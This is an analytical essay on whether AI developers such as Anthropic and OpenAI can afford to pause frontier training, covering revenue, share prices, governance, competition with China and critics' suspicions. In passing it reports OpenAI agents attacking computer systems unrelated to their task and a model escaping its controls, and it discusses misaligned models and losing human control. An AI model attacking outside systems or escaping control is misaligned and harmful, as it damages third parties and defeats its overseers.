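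The money a developer lost by pausing alone would also strengthen a competitor. If OpenAI picked up all $15.4 billion of Anthropic's lost existing business, its revenue of about $50 billion a year would rise by 31%. In a joint pause, much of the missing growth might be delayed rather than lost to competitors, because customers waiting for better models could buy them from the same developers once training resumed.

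In a joint pause, open-weight models would hurt paused developers mainly by pushing down prices. Anthropic has already faced some of this pressure, with price cuts on new models and contract discounts reducing its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3%. A 20% price cut across all its products would reduce revenue by $3.4 billion a quarter if it brought no extra sales. Because the cost of serving customers would stay the same, gross profit would fall by a larger percentage than revenue, between 24% and 31%.

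The leading developers would also lose revenue if they closed the accounts of customers who copied their models. Cape Fear Advisors reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though copying was only one way to break the rules.

Computing contracts could worsen price competition during a joint pause. Normally a developer has no reason to sell below the cost of serving a customer, which was $1.50 a task in the insurer example. But if it has already promised to pay for the chips and has nothing else to run on them, selling a task for $1 brings in more than leaving them idle. Several paused developers would have idle chips at the same time, so each would find it harder to resell them and would be more tempted to use them by undercutting the others. Prices for closed models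 would then fall close to those of open-weight models, even if the open-weight models had not yet caught up.

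## How investors respond to a pause and to open-weight competition

A year-long pause might cost Anthropic $40 billion to $60 billion of revenue, but its shareholders could lose far more if they came to expect less growth afterwards.

Suppose investors expect a developer to earn $2 billion next year, $4 billion the year after, $8 billion in the third year and $16 billion every year after that. If they want a 10% annual return, the company is worth 2/1.1 + 4/1.1² + 8/1.1³ + (16/0.1)/1.1³, or $131 billion. The first three years account for $11 billion of that.

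If the developer pauses and investors conclude that open-weight rivals will hold its later profit to $12 billion a year, its value drops by $30 billion to $101 billion, even if profit in the first three years matches their earlier expectations. That loss is 15 times next year's profit, but the company's accounts would not show it for three years.

A pause could also raise the developer's value. If investors thought the pause made a disastrous accident or a harsh new law less likely, they might accept a 9% return, and the original profits would be worth $149 billion. So theory alone doesn't determine whether a developer's shares should rise or fall when it pauses.

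### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17%. The company lost about $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million, and investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips.

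Cheaper training methods could reduce the number of chips Nvidia sells. A developer such as OpenAI can use the same methods to cut its own costs, but it also faces a cheaper rival that pushes its prices down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies at the time, with no share price that could fall that day. Neither had paused, so the episode is evidence only about investors' fear of open-weight competition, not their response to a pause.

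Investors' fear faded quickly. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. Anthropic raised money in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and OpenAI at $300 billion at the end of that month, both far above the valuations in their previous funding rounds.

In early 2025, a columnist suggested that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture capital firms that had bet everything on the two leading developers. In Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, the same columnist acknowledges that both developers have since released much more powerful models and greatly increased their revenue. That recovery should give little reassurance to a company considering a pause, because a paused developer could not have responded to DeepSeek's R1 with better models.

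### Doubts before the share offerings

The doubts returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. By then, venture capital firms were heavily exposed to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had received more than 60% of the venture money committed to US start-ups in the first half of the year. The firms were counting on the two companies' share offerings to repay their own backers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said people should use excellent open-source models, and he, Microsoft and Meta signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. Axios notes that the signatories probably expect such models to increase demand for what they sell.

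SpaceX was the nearest thing to a listed AI developer of this kind. About two weeks after K3's release, its shares were 49% below their peak and 15% below their IPO price. But SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so the fall is a poor measure of what investors thought of language models.

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's valuation did not fall between June and November. It was $965 billion in June. In November the company priced its shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, according to Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026).

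At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion or at least $1.44 trillion, depending on which shares are counted. A Chinese market report, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.85% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), valued the company at $1.32 trillion when the shares stood at about $100, which implies 13.2 billion shares. Reuters reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day. The shares had never traded above $115.10 by then, so there must have been at least 17.4 billion shares in that count. The higher count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Private funding rounds usually count those too, so the higher value is the fairer comparison with June.

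Both totals include about $118 billion in new cash from the offering and the private sale alongside it. Without that cash, the business was worth about $1.33 trillion on the higher count and $0.98 trillion on the lower, which is barely more than in June.

Anthropic's annualized revenue grew faster than its valuation, rising from about $47 billion to $81 billion over the same months. Investors therefore went from paying about 20 times annualized revenue to paying 18 times, or 14 times on the lower count. Open-weight competition, Anthropic's slowing growth, and the general fall in AI shares during November may each have contributed to that decline, but we can't tell from the valuations how much each one did. We also can't tell whether the valuation dipped temporarily in July or August, because Anthropic's shares had no public price then.

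OpenAI decided not to list its shares in 2026. Market conditions in the second half of the year gave any AI company a reason to wait. A listing would also have required OpenAI to publish detailed accounts when its revenue turned out to be well below the widely reported figure. Either reason could explain the postponement without the training halts, so the decision is weak evidence that investors punish a pause. Without a listing, there is also no daily share price to show how investors reacted to the September halt.

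### Anthropic's shares after the delay

Anthropic's shares were volatile in their first days of trading, before Amodei had announced anything about a delay. They closed at just over $97 on 19 November, while US indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Within days they had fallen as low as $73.85 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). They then rose 11% on Friday 27 November.

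Anthropic announced the pause on a Monday, before the market opened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares rose roughly 7% at the opening. They closed almost 16% up at $106.45, their highest close since the listing, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*, a Chinese market report.

| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | Other news |
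|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Just over $97 | +17% from the offer price | First day of trading |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8% | AI shares falling generally |
| 25 November | $82.79 | Up | Second close in a row below the offer price |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11% | Nasdaq index up 2.3% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +16% | Delay announced; rumours about cryptography; Nasdaq up 1.5% |
| 1 December | About $110.80 | +4% | First full day after Anthropic's cryptography papers |
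| 2 December | $111.78 | +1% | Technology companies call for faster adoption of new encryption |
| 3 December | About $119.70 | +7% | Two large security companies up about 17% at midday |

The closes for 20 and 25 November and 1 December are calculated from reported percentage changes. The figure for 3 December comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which is timestamped about three hours before the market closed, so it may be an intraday price. On 4 December, falls in Nvidia and other AI shares wiped out the market's gain for the week, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

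Even on the lower share count, the rise on 30 November added about $190 billion to Anthropic's value. By the highest estimate, a six-week delay would lose the company $9.5 billion in revenue over a year. A gain that large must reflect either a big change in what investors expect of later years or something unrelated to the delay.

### Separating the delay from everything else

Economists use an event study to isolate the effect of one announcement on a share's price. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of daily prices, and subtract that expected movement from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return, *R* − (*α* + *βM*), where *R* is the share's return that day, *M* is the market's return, *β* is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and *α* is the share's average daily drift.

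Anthropic's shares had only five daily changes before 30 November, too few to estimate *β*. If the shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq index, the market's rise would account for about 3 percentage points of the 16, leaving 13. But on the Friday before, they moved almost five times as much as the index. If that ratio was normal, the market's rise would account for about 7 points, leaving 9.

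Other AI companies were also recovering from a bad month. Moadel calculates that Anthropic gained 34% in the week to 2 December, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing capacity and had not delayed a model, gained 23% and 18%.

Ordinary volatility makes the problem worse. Two of the five earlier daily changes were 8% or more. A six-week delay that did no lasting harm should lower a company's value by about 1%, and no statistical method could detect an effect that small in a single day of such trading. With a standard deviation of 8% a day, detecting it would take around 250 similar announcements.

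The rumours about cryptography are the most obvious rival explanation. The weekend before the announcement, people in the industry were saying that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) relays a New York Post report that investors expected the company to announce such a result. Such a discovery would suggest that Anthropic's unreleased models were very strong, which could easily matter more to its value than six weeks of pretraining.

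As a rough check, movements in security companies' shares fit the rumours better than they fit the pause. A threat to encryption should increase demand for these companies' products, and figures from 24/7 Wall St. show that Cloudflare rose 11% and Palo Alto Networks 10% on 30 November, when the S&P 500 gained less than 1%. Both companies and Anthropic rose together again on 3 December, when cryptography was still in the news and Anthropic had announced no new delay.

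Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic published its papers on 30 November, and Cloudflare said the work was theoretical and did not affect encryption in use. If the day's gain had rested only on hopes of a dramatic break, the shares should have fallen back on 1 December, but they rose about 4%. This evidence is unclear, though, because US agencies soon reported that American companies had disclosed other discoveries that did affect some encryption in use, and investors may have heard of those too.

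Traders usually react to a clear announcement within minutes, and Amodei's announcement was already public when the market opened. The shares gained a further 8% between the opening and the close, which suggests that later news or general buying caused about half of the rise. To separate these causes, an event study would need minute-by-minute prices matched to the times when Amodei's essay, the first rumours and the papers appeared.

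Some investors may have known about the delay before 30 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect against theft. If this was the same delay, the only news on 30 November was that it would last until January. In that case, investors bought the shares at $83, above the advertised range, after much of the bad news had been disclosed. That would be better evidence of their tolerance for a delay than anything that happened on 30 November.

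The small supply of shares could have exaggerated every price movement, because even a few eager buyers can then move the price a long way. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, between 6% and 9% of the company depending on the count. Most other holders cannot sell yet. Some buyers may also have bought early in case Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index in December, since funds that track the index would then have to buy.

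Other companies' share prices don't suggest that investors expected the delay to spread. A wider slowdown in training would reduce demand for chips, yet Nvidia rose 1.4% on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose more than 7%. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and sells it computing capacity, so Alphabet's rise could reflect Anthropic's success rather than a rival's gain from the delay.

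The evidence still limits how bad the reaction can have been. A loss of a fifth of Anthropic's value, as in the example of the developer whose later profits shrank, would have been very hard to hide behind other news, but a loss of 5% could have gone unnoticed. This limit applies only to a short delay with a planned end, during which customers could still buy every product. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, investors will have to judge a delay whose end is less certain, and economists will be able to compare their reaction with about 30 days of earlier trading.

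### How far Anthropic's managers can ignore shareholders

At most listed companies, unhappy shareholders can vote out the directors, and the new directors can replace the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out three arrangements that would prevent the company's shareholders from doing this if they were unhappy with the January decision.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors who approved a pause for safety could therefore defend it even if it cost shareholders money. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over this balancing if together they own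 at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no personal stake in it, so such a suit would probably fail.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the voting power on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and their buyers could not elect a director or force a sale of the company even if they all voted together.

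The protection lets managers pause when shareholders object, but also lets them continue when shareholders would prefer caution. Only the Trust can replace most of the board, and its trustees could use that power to oppose or support a pause. The prospectus also warns that the directors' wider duties may reduce the value of the ordinary shares. This makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were misled, provided the company reports any pause accurately.

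Shareholders can still sell, which could lower the share price. A lower price has no direct effect on the managers' votes, but it makes raising money and hiring staff more expensive. To raise $26 billion at $106 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 245 million new shares. At half that price, it would have to issue twice as many, shrinking every existing shareholder's stake further.

Suppliers and lenders can apply pressure without holding voting shares. Many of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting stock, but the company still owes them for computing capacity, and Google can withhold promised funding if revenue falls short. According to AOL figures relayed by AiSeek, the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic's models became outdated during a pause, those platforms could steer customers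 towards other developers' models or their own. Banks could charge more interest or decline to renew a credit line.

Employees may have the most immediate influence. A researcher who received $1 million of stock at the first day's closing price would have seen it fall to about $760,000 at the low a few days later. If a pause caused a similar, lasting fall, rivals could hire that researcher away by matching the original pay, and if only one company paused, several rivals would have reason to try. Insiders who agreed not to sell for 180 days can first sell around mid-May 2027, so they have a personal interest in how investors feel about the company that spring, when the effects of a longer delay would be starting to show.

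Some staff would favor a pause, and it might give them a reason to stay. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that a former employee who resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

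## What developers, officials and critics say stands in the way of a pause

On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of each other. None of them announced that they would stop training. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that most people realize there is too much money at stake to stop, though the companies may only be choosing between historic riches and slightly smaller ones. Amodei and the White House instead cite China as the obstacle. Some critics suspect that the companies want to slow down to protect their business, and others doubt that a pause would do much good even if every rival joined it.

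### Fear that a rival will take the customers

Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the commercial argument against a pause in 华尔街见闻's *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*. If a company holds back a product for three months to test its safety more fully and a competitor releases its next model a week later, Liu expects market share to shift quickly, as developers start building on the competitor's model, business customers leave and investors lose confidence. The companies would therefore like to stop together, with a regulator or some other body as referee, but none wants to go first.

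They can hold that position sincerely. In the earlier one-year example, Anthropic lost about $57 billion of revenue by pausing alone and about $33 billion by pausing with the other closed developers. A company that thought a pause was worth $45 billion would join the others but refuse to pause alone. It would also want an independent party to check compliance, because a developer that secretly kept training could take customers from those that kept their word.

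EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, republished from The Conversation, argues that scientific rivals sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. In 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California did much to keep DNA research from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of its risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. The case also shows that haste can be bad for business, since American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months after two crashes.

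The developers accept part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access even if other developers did not, but he wanted limits on the rate of progress to cover the whole industry. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reads this as an acknowledgement that safety conflicts with commercial and geopolitical competition. Anthropic had already called in June for a system for governments and developers to decide together when to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

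Amodei also thinks competition can reward caution. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best when the cautious company is in the lead. That gives Anthropic both a safety reason and a commercial one to stay ahead, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which is motivating the company.

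Altman denies that fear of commercial loss would keep OpenAI from pausing. In a statement that Liu quotes, he said anyone who thinks otherwise deeply misunderstands the company. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him saying he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development altogether. In the same interview, he called a share listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and ruled one out before 2027. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said "then it falls" in October about a possible drop in the company's share price.

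Liu is sceptical because The Information reported in April that Altman privately wanted to list OpenAI as early as the last quarter of 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, thought the company was not ready because its revenue growth was slowing and it had promised to spend $600 billion on servers over five years. Liu doesn't know what changed Altman's mind, but assumes commercial reasons played a part.

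Even if Altman means what he said, he can promise only that OpenAI would accept a loss, not that its rivals would stop. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Altman told staff that week that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other developers, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree.

Investors have said little in this debate. Liu predicts that they would lose confidence, and Altman, in promising to stand up to them, assumes that they would object. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, which gives that assumption little support, although other news could explain the rise.

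### Fear of losing the lead over China

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

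Until they have that agreement, he wrote, slowing down within democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", and slowing by more than that would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead and endanger national security.

If China is *L* months behind and keeps up the Americans' former pace, while the Americans slow to a fraction *r* of that pace, China catches up after *L* / (1 − *r*) months. David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI until March, estimated in June that the Americans led by six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). By that estimate, China would catch up in 6 to 9 months if the Americans stopped completely, and in 12 to 18 months if they halved their speed. In both cases, the Americans would by then be six to nine months behind where they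 would otherwise have been, so a gentler slowdown lasts longer without adding to the total delay.

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of six to nine months would be too short for that delay. His plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or a longer lead, which helps explain why he wants to keep advanced chips out of China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

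In November, he gave three reasons for calling a pause or stop in AI development infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Only the first reason involves a rival, and none is commercial. The reasons better explain why he considers a pause undesirable than why he considers it infeasible.

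President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September because he feared losing ground to China, EconoTimes reports. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, also warned that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, but he dared the companies to slow down. He told them that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it.

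Sacks objected to what the companies wanted in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an official approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that companies pay for harm their products cause. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

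Sacks's two positions are hard to reconcile, because a voluntary slowdown would give China as much time as a compulsory one. He could hold both if he expected any voluntary slowdown to be brief, or doubted that the companies would accept his dare.

Altman replied within two days that OpenAI would not wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that its precautions are adequate, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. But Altman stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. A company can write safety cases alone, but an agreement between competitors to limit what they build could break antitrust law. Amodei thinks some of the most useful kinds of coordination will need government support for that reason.

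Liu and Amodei both expect a rival to catch up with a developer that stops. But Liu has in mind a company whose next model may be a week away, and he describes a loss of customers and capital. Amodei fears an authoritarian government that could use AI to gain permanent military superiority. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he says it doesn't matter for this purpose whether such a government publishes its models' weights, and that the most dangerous model may never go on sale. An open-weight model that summarizes insurance claims could cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue without giving any army an advantage.

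A law that made every American developer pause would remove most of Liu's reason for not going first, but it would leave the threat that worries Amodei. An agreement with China alone would remove most of that threat but leave Liu's reason in place, because American companies would still be racing each other. Controls on chip exports help with both problems, since they hold back China's military projects and the Chinese companies that sell cheap models. It is therefore hard to tell from a developer's support for export controls which problem it cares about more.

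### The suspicion that slowing down would pay

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

However, his test can't distinguish between the two commercial explanations. A company might refuse to slow down alone because it wants rules that hurt its competitors or because, as Liu argues, it fears losing customers. A company that did slow down could also still lobby for such rules afterwards.

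EconoTimes describes how the leading developers might benefit from a slowdown. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary slowdown could also delay harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily halt advanced AI development. Meanwhile, the leading developers could earn back what they spent on their existing models.

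Standards favour large companies because much of the cost of meeting them is fixed. If compulsory tests cost $50 million for each new model, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but half the annual revenue of an open-weight developer that earned $100 million. The same rule might therefore drive the smaller company out of the market.

EconoTimes also suggests that a pause could be a convenient public excuse if models had stopped improving. This is the weakest part of the case, because METR's measurements show progress speeding up in 2026, and Amodei gave that acceleration as one of his reasons for slowing down.

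*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a commercial explanation for slowing down that does not depend on new rules. It suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If customers and investors care more about reliability and profit, a developer could slow down to please them while saying it did so for safety.

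How profitable a slowdown would be is less clear. Anthropic would probably lose revenue even in a joint pause, so it would gain financially only if it also cut spending sharply or held back the open-weight rivals that limit its prices. That is why critics focus so much on Anthropic's policy on open weights.

The dispute over that policy began in July, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 50 technology companies signed the letter Nvidia had organized in defence of open weights. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Sacks said on a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He argued that American companies can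 legally download published weights, build on them and run them without sending any data to China. He said that labelling the models as products of intellectual property theft would deter those companies and cripple American open-source development.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns. But he sees an extra risk in open weights because developers cannot easily add safeguards to a published model, monitor its use or take it back. This matters if someone wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

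*Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试* (李, 2026) summarizes the three measures he proposed instead. The United States would tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and act against industrial-scale distillation. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would have to pass safety tests before release.

His critics think these measures would have much the same effect as a ban. Masnick writes in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". The software developer Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, likewise argues that advocating what amounts to a ban is the same as advocating one. The measures would hurt Chinese developers, which rent American chips and learn from American models' answers, though how much they learn this way is disputed. But many open-weight models would remain, including those too weak to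 need testing and those that American companies train with their own chips and methods.

The hardest question is what the compulsory tests would measure. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon would treat open and closed models alike, but a test of whether safeguards can prevent misuse would be much harder for open-weight models to pass, because people who download the weights can retrain them to remove the safeguards. A safeguard test might be justified on safety grounds and still protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors.

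Amodei says he has long held these views on China and misuse, and that Anthropic has advocated regulation even when doing so drew accusations of regulatory capture. Long-held views are some evidence against opportunism, though Anthropic could still profit from beliefs he sincerely holds. Lawmakers can judge the proposed tests without deciding which motive came first.

### Doubts that a pause would do much good

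Some objections to a pause would remain even if no rival could take advantage of it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm of a cure arriving late. If a pause delayed such cures by a year, people who would otherwise have been treated in time would die.

Whether a pause is worth that loss depends on how much it would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8.3 billion. Even if advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Oreskovic reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts that chance at over 10% within a decade. If he is right,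 a year's pause would be worthwhile even if it removed only a tenth of that risk. It would not be worthwhile if the risk is far smaller than he thinks, or if safety researchers could do little with the time.

Sacks thinks the danger is exaggerated and has said "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Altman says the world has to accept some "bad things" that people do with AI in return for its benefits, but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, 2026). He told Fortune that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. He also expects the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but to be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

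When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei doubted that researchers could make good use of one, because he thought the models were too weak to teach them much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". That supports a full pause as well as the slowdown he prefers, because a developer that stopped training could keep studying its existing models. But it would not learn about problems that appear only in stronger ones.

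The AI Futures Project agrees that short delays achieve little, but concludes that developers should stop for longer. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland reports that the group expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

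The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants the two countries to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down by other means. Amodei thinks the lead over China limits how far the United States can slow down before it has an agreement, whereas the AI Futures Project would give up some of that lead to get one.

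A pause could make American promises more believable because the United States would be giving something up. A government that offered to slow down while its own companies raced ahead would look as if it were stalling. But China could also use the pause to catch up, and Berkowitz sees no sign that anyone there is having similar second thoughts. Altman wants the two countries to cooperate on safety rules while they compete, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would fall far short of an agreement to stop training.

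If Sacks's estimate of the lead is right, American developers who stopped for three months while talks failed would restart three to six months ahead of China, with half to two thirds of the country's lead left. A company that stopped for the same three months could lose its entire lead over open-weight models, because on the shortest estimates of the lag, they would match its newest product by then.

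## What developers' conduct shows about their reasons

Fear of losing customers and fear of losing to China would usually both lead a developer to keep training. To tell which fear motivates it, we need situations in which the two would lead it to act differently.

| Situation | A developer that mainly fears for its sales would | A developer that mainly fears China's progress would |
|---|---|---|
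| An American company publishes a strong open-weight model | Worry as much as about an equally strong Chinese one | Worry much less |
| All American developers agree to stop while China's continue | Join them | Refuse, or stop only briefly |
| China's developers stop while American rivals continue | Refuse to stop | Be willing to stop |
| The developer has a large income from other products, or someone covers its losses | Resist less | Resist just as much |

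The clearest evidence would come from an agreement that bound only American developers or only Chinese ones, but neither exists. A developer may also have both fears, or a different reason. If it believes that AI will be safer with a careful company among the leaders, it will refuse to stop alone even if it cares little about money or China.

### Delays that developers chose alone

OpenAI in September and Anthropic in November each stopped some training while every rival continued. Neither fear can therefore be absolute.

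Anthropic's six-week delay is more informative because no incident forced it. Sacks thinks the United States leads China by six to nine months, so the delay equals about 15% to 23% of that lead. Amodei says one American developer's lead over another is rarely longer than a few months, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay therefore put more of Anthropic's commercial position at risk than of the country's lead, which counts against the idea that fear of losing sales overrides everything else.

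It is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic's other research continued and the company had just raised about $118 billion. OpenAI's halt is even weaker evidence, since a company whose model has just escaped its controls may have little choice but to stop.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave investors and the public much the same message about slowing down alone. After reading the October prospectus closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and Amodei took the same position in his September essay. He also promised in the essay that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but didn't rank the two concerns.

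The messages to the two audiences differed more on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written for general readers, reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It adds that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable and might make it easier for humans to lose control. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's June call was for a coordinated slowdown when models begin building their successors. In September, Amodei wrote that this kind of progress must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

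Mowshowitz finds a different emphasis in the prospectus: Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. This is his summary, not the filing's wording. If it is accurate, Anthropic told investors that its ability to compete depends on using AI to improve AI, which its chief executive had told the public it might have to give up. This is the best sign of commercial pressure in the filing.

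Anthropic stated in its S-1 filing that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes.

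Anthropic then amended the filing twice in nine days. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The threshold is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic had decided that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had published a judgement, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

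The 2 November amendment also made the filing more consistent with the essays. 李 reports that Anthropic told investors it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. Later that month, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic were worried only about its sales, it would have had little reason to rule out a profitable method in advance, though a law would bind its American rivals too.

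A prospectus is a poor guide to which fear is greater, because American law lets investors sue over important risks that a company left out. Companies therefore list nearly everything that could hurt their income. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Competition would feature prominently in such a list even if Anthropic's managers worried mostly about China.

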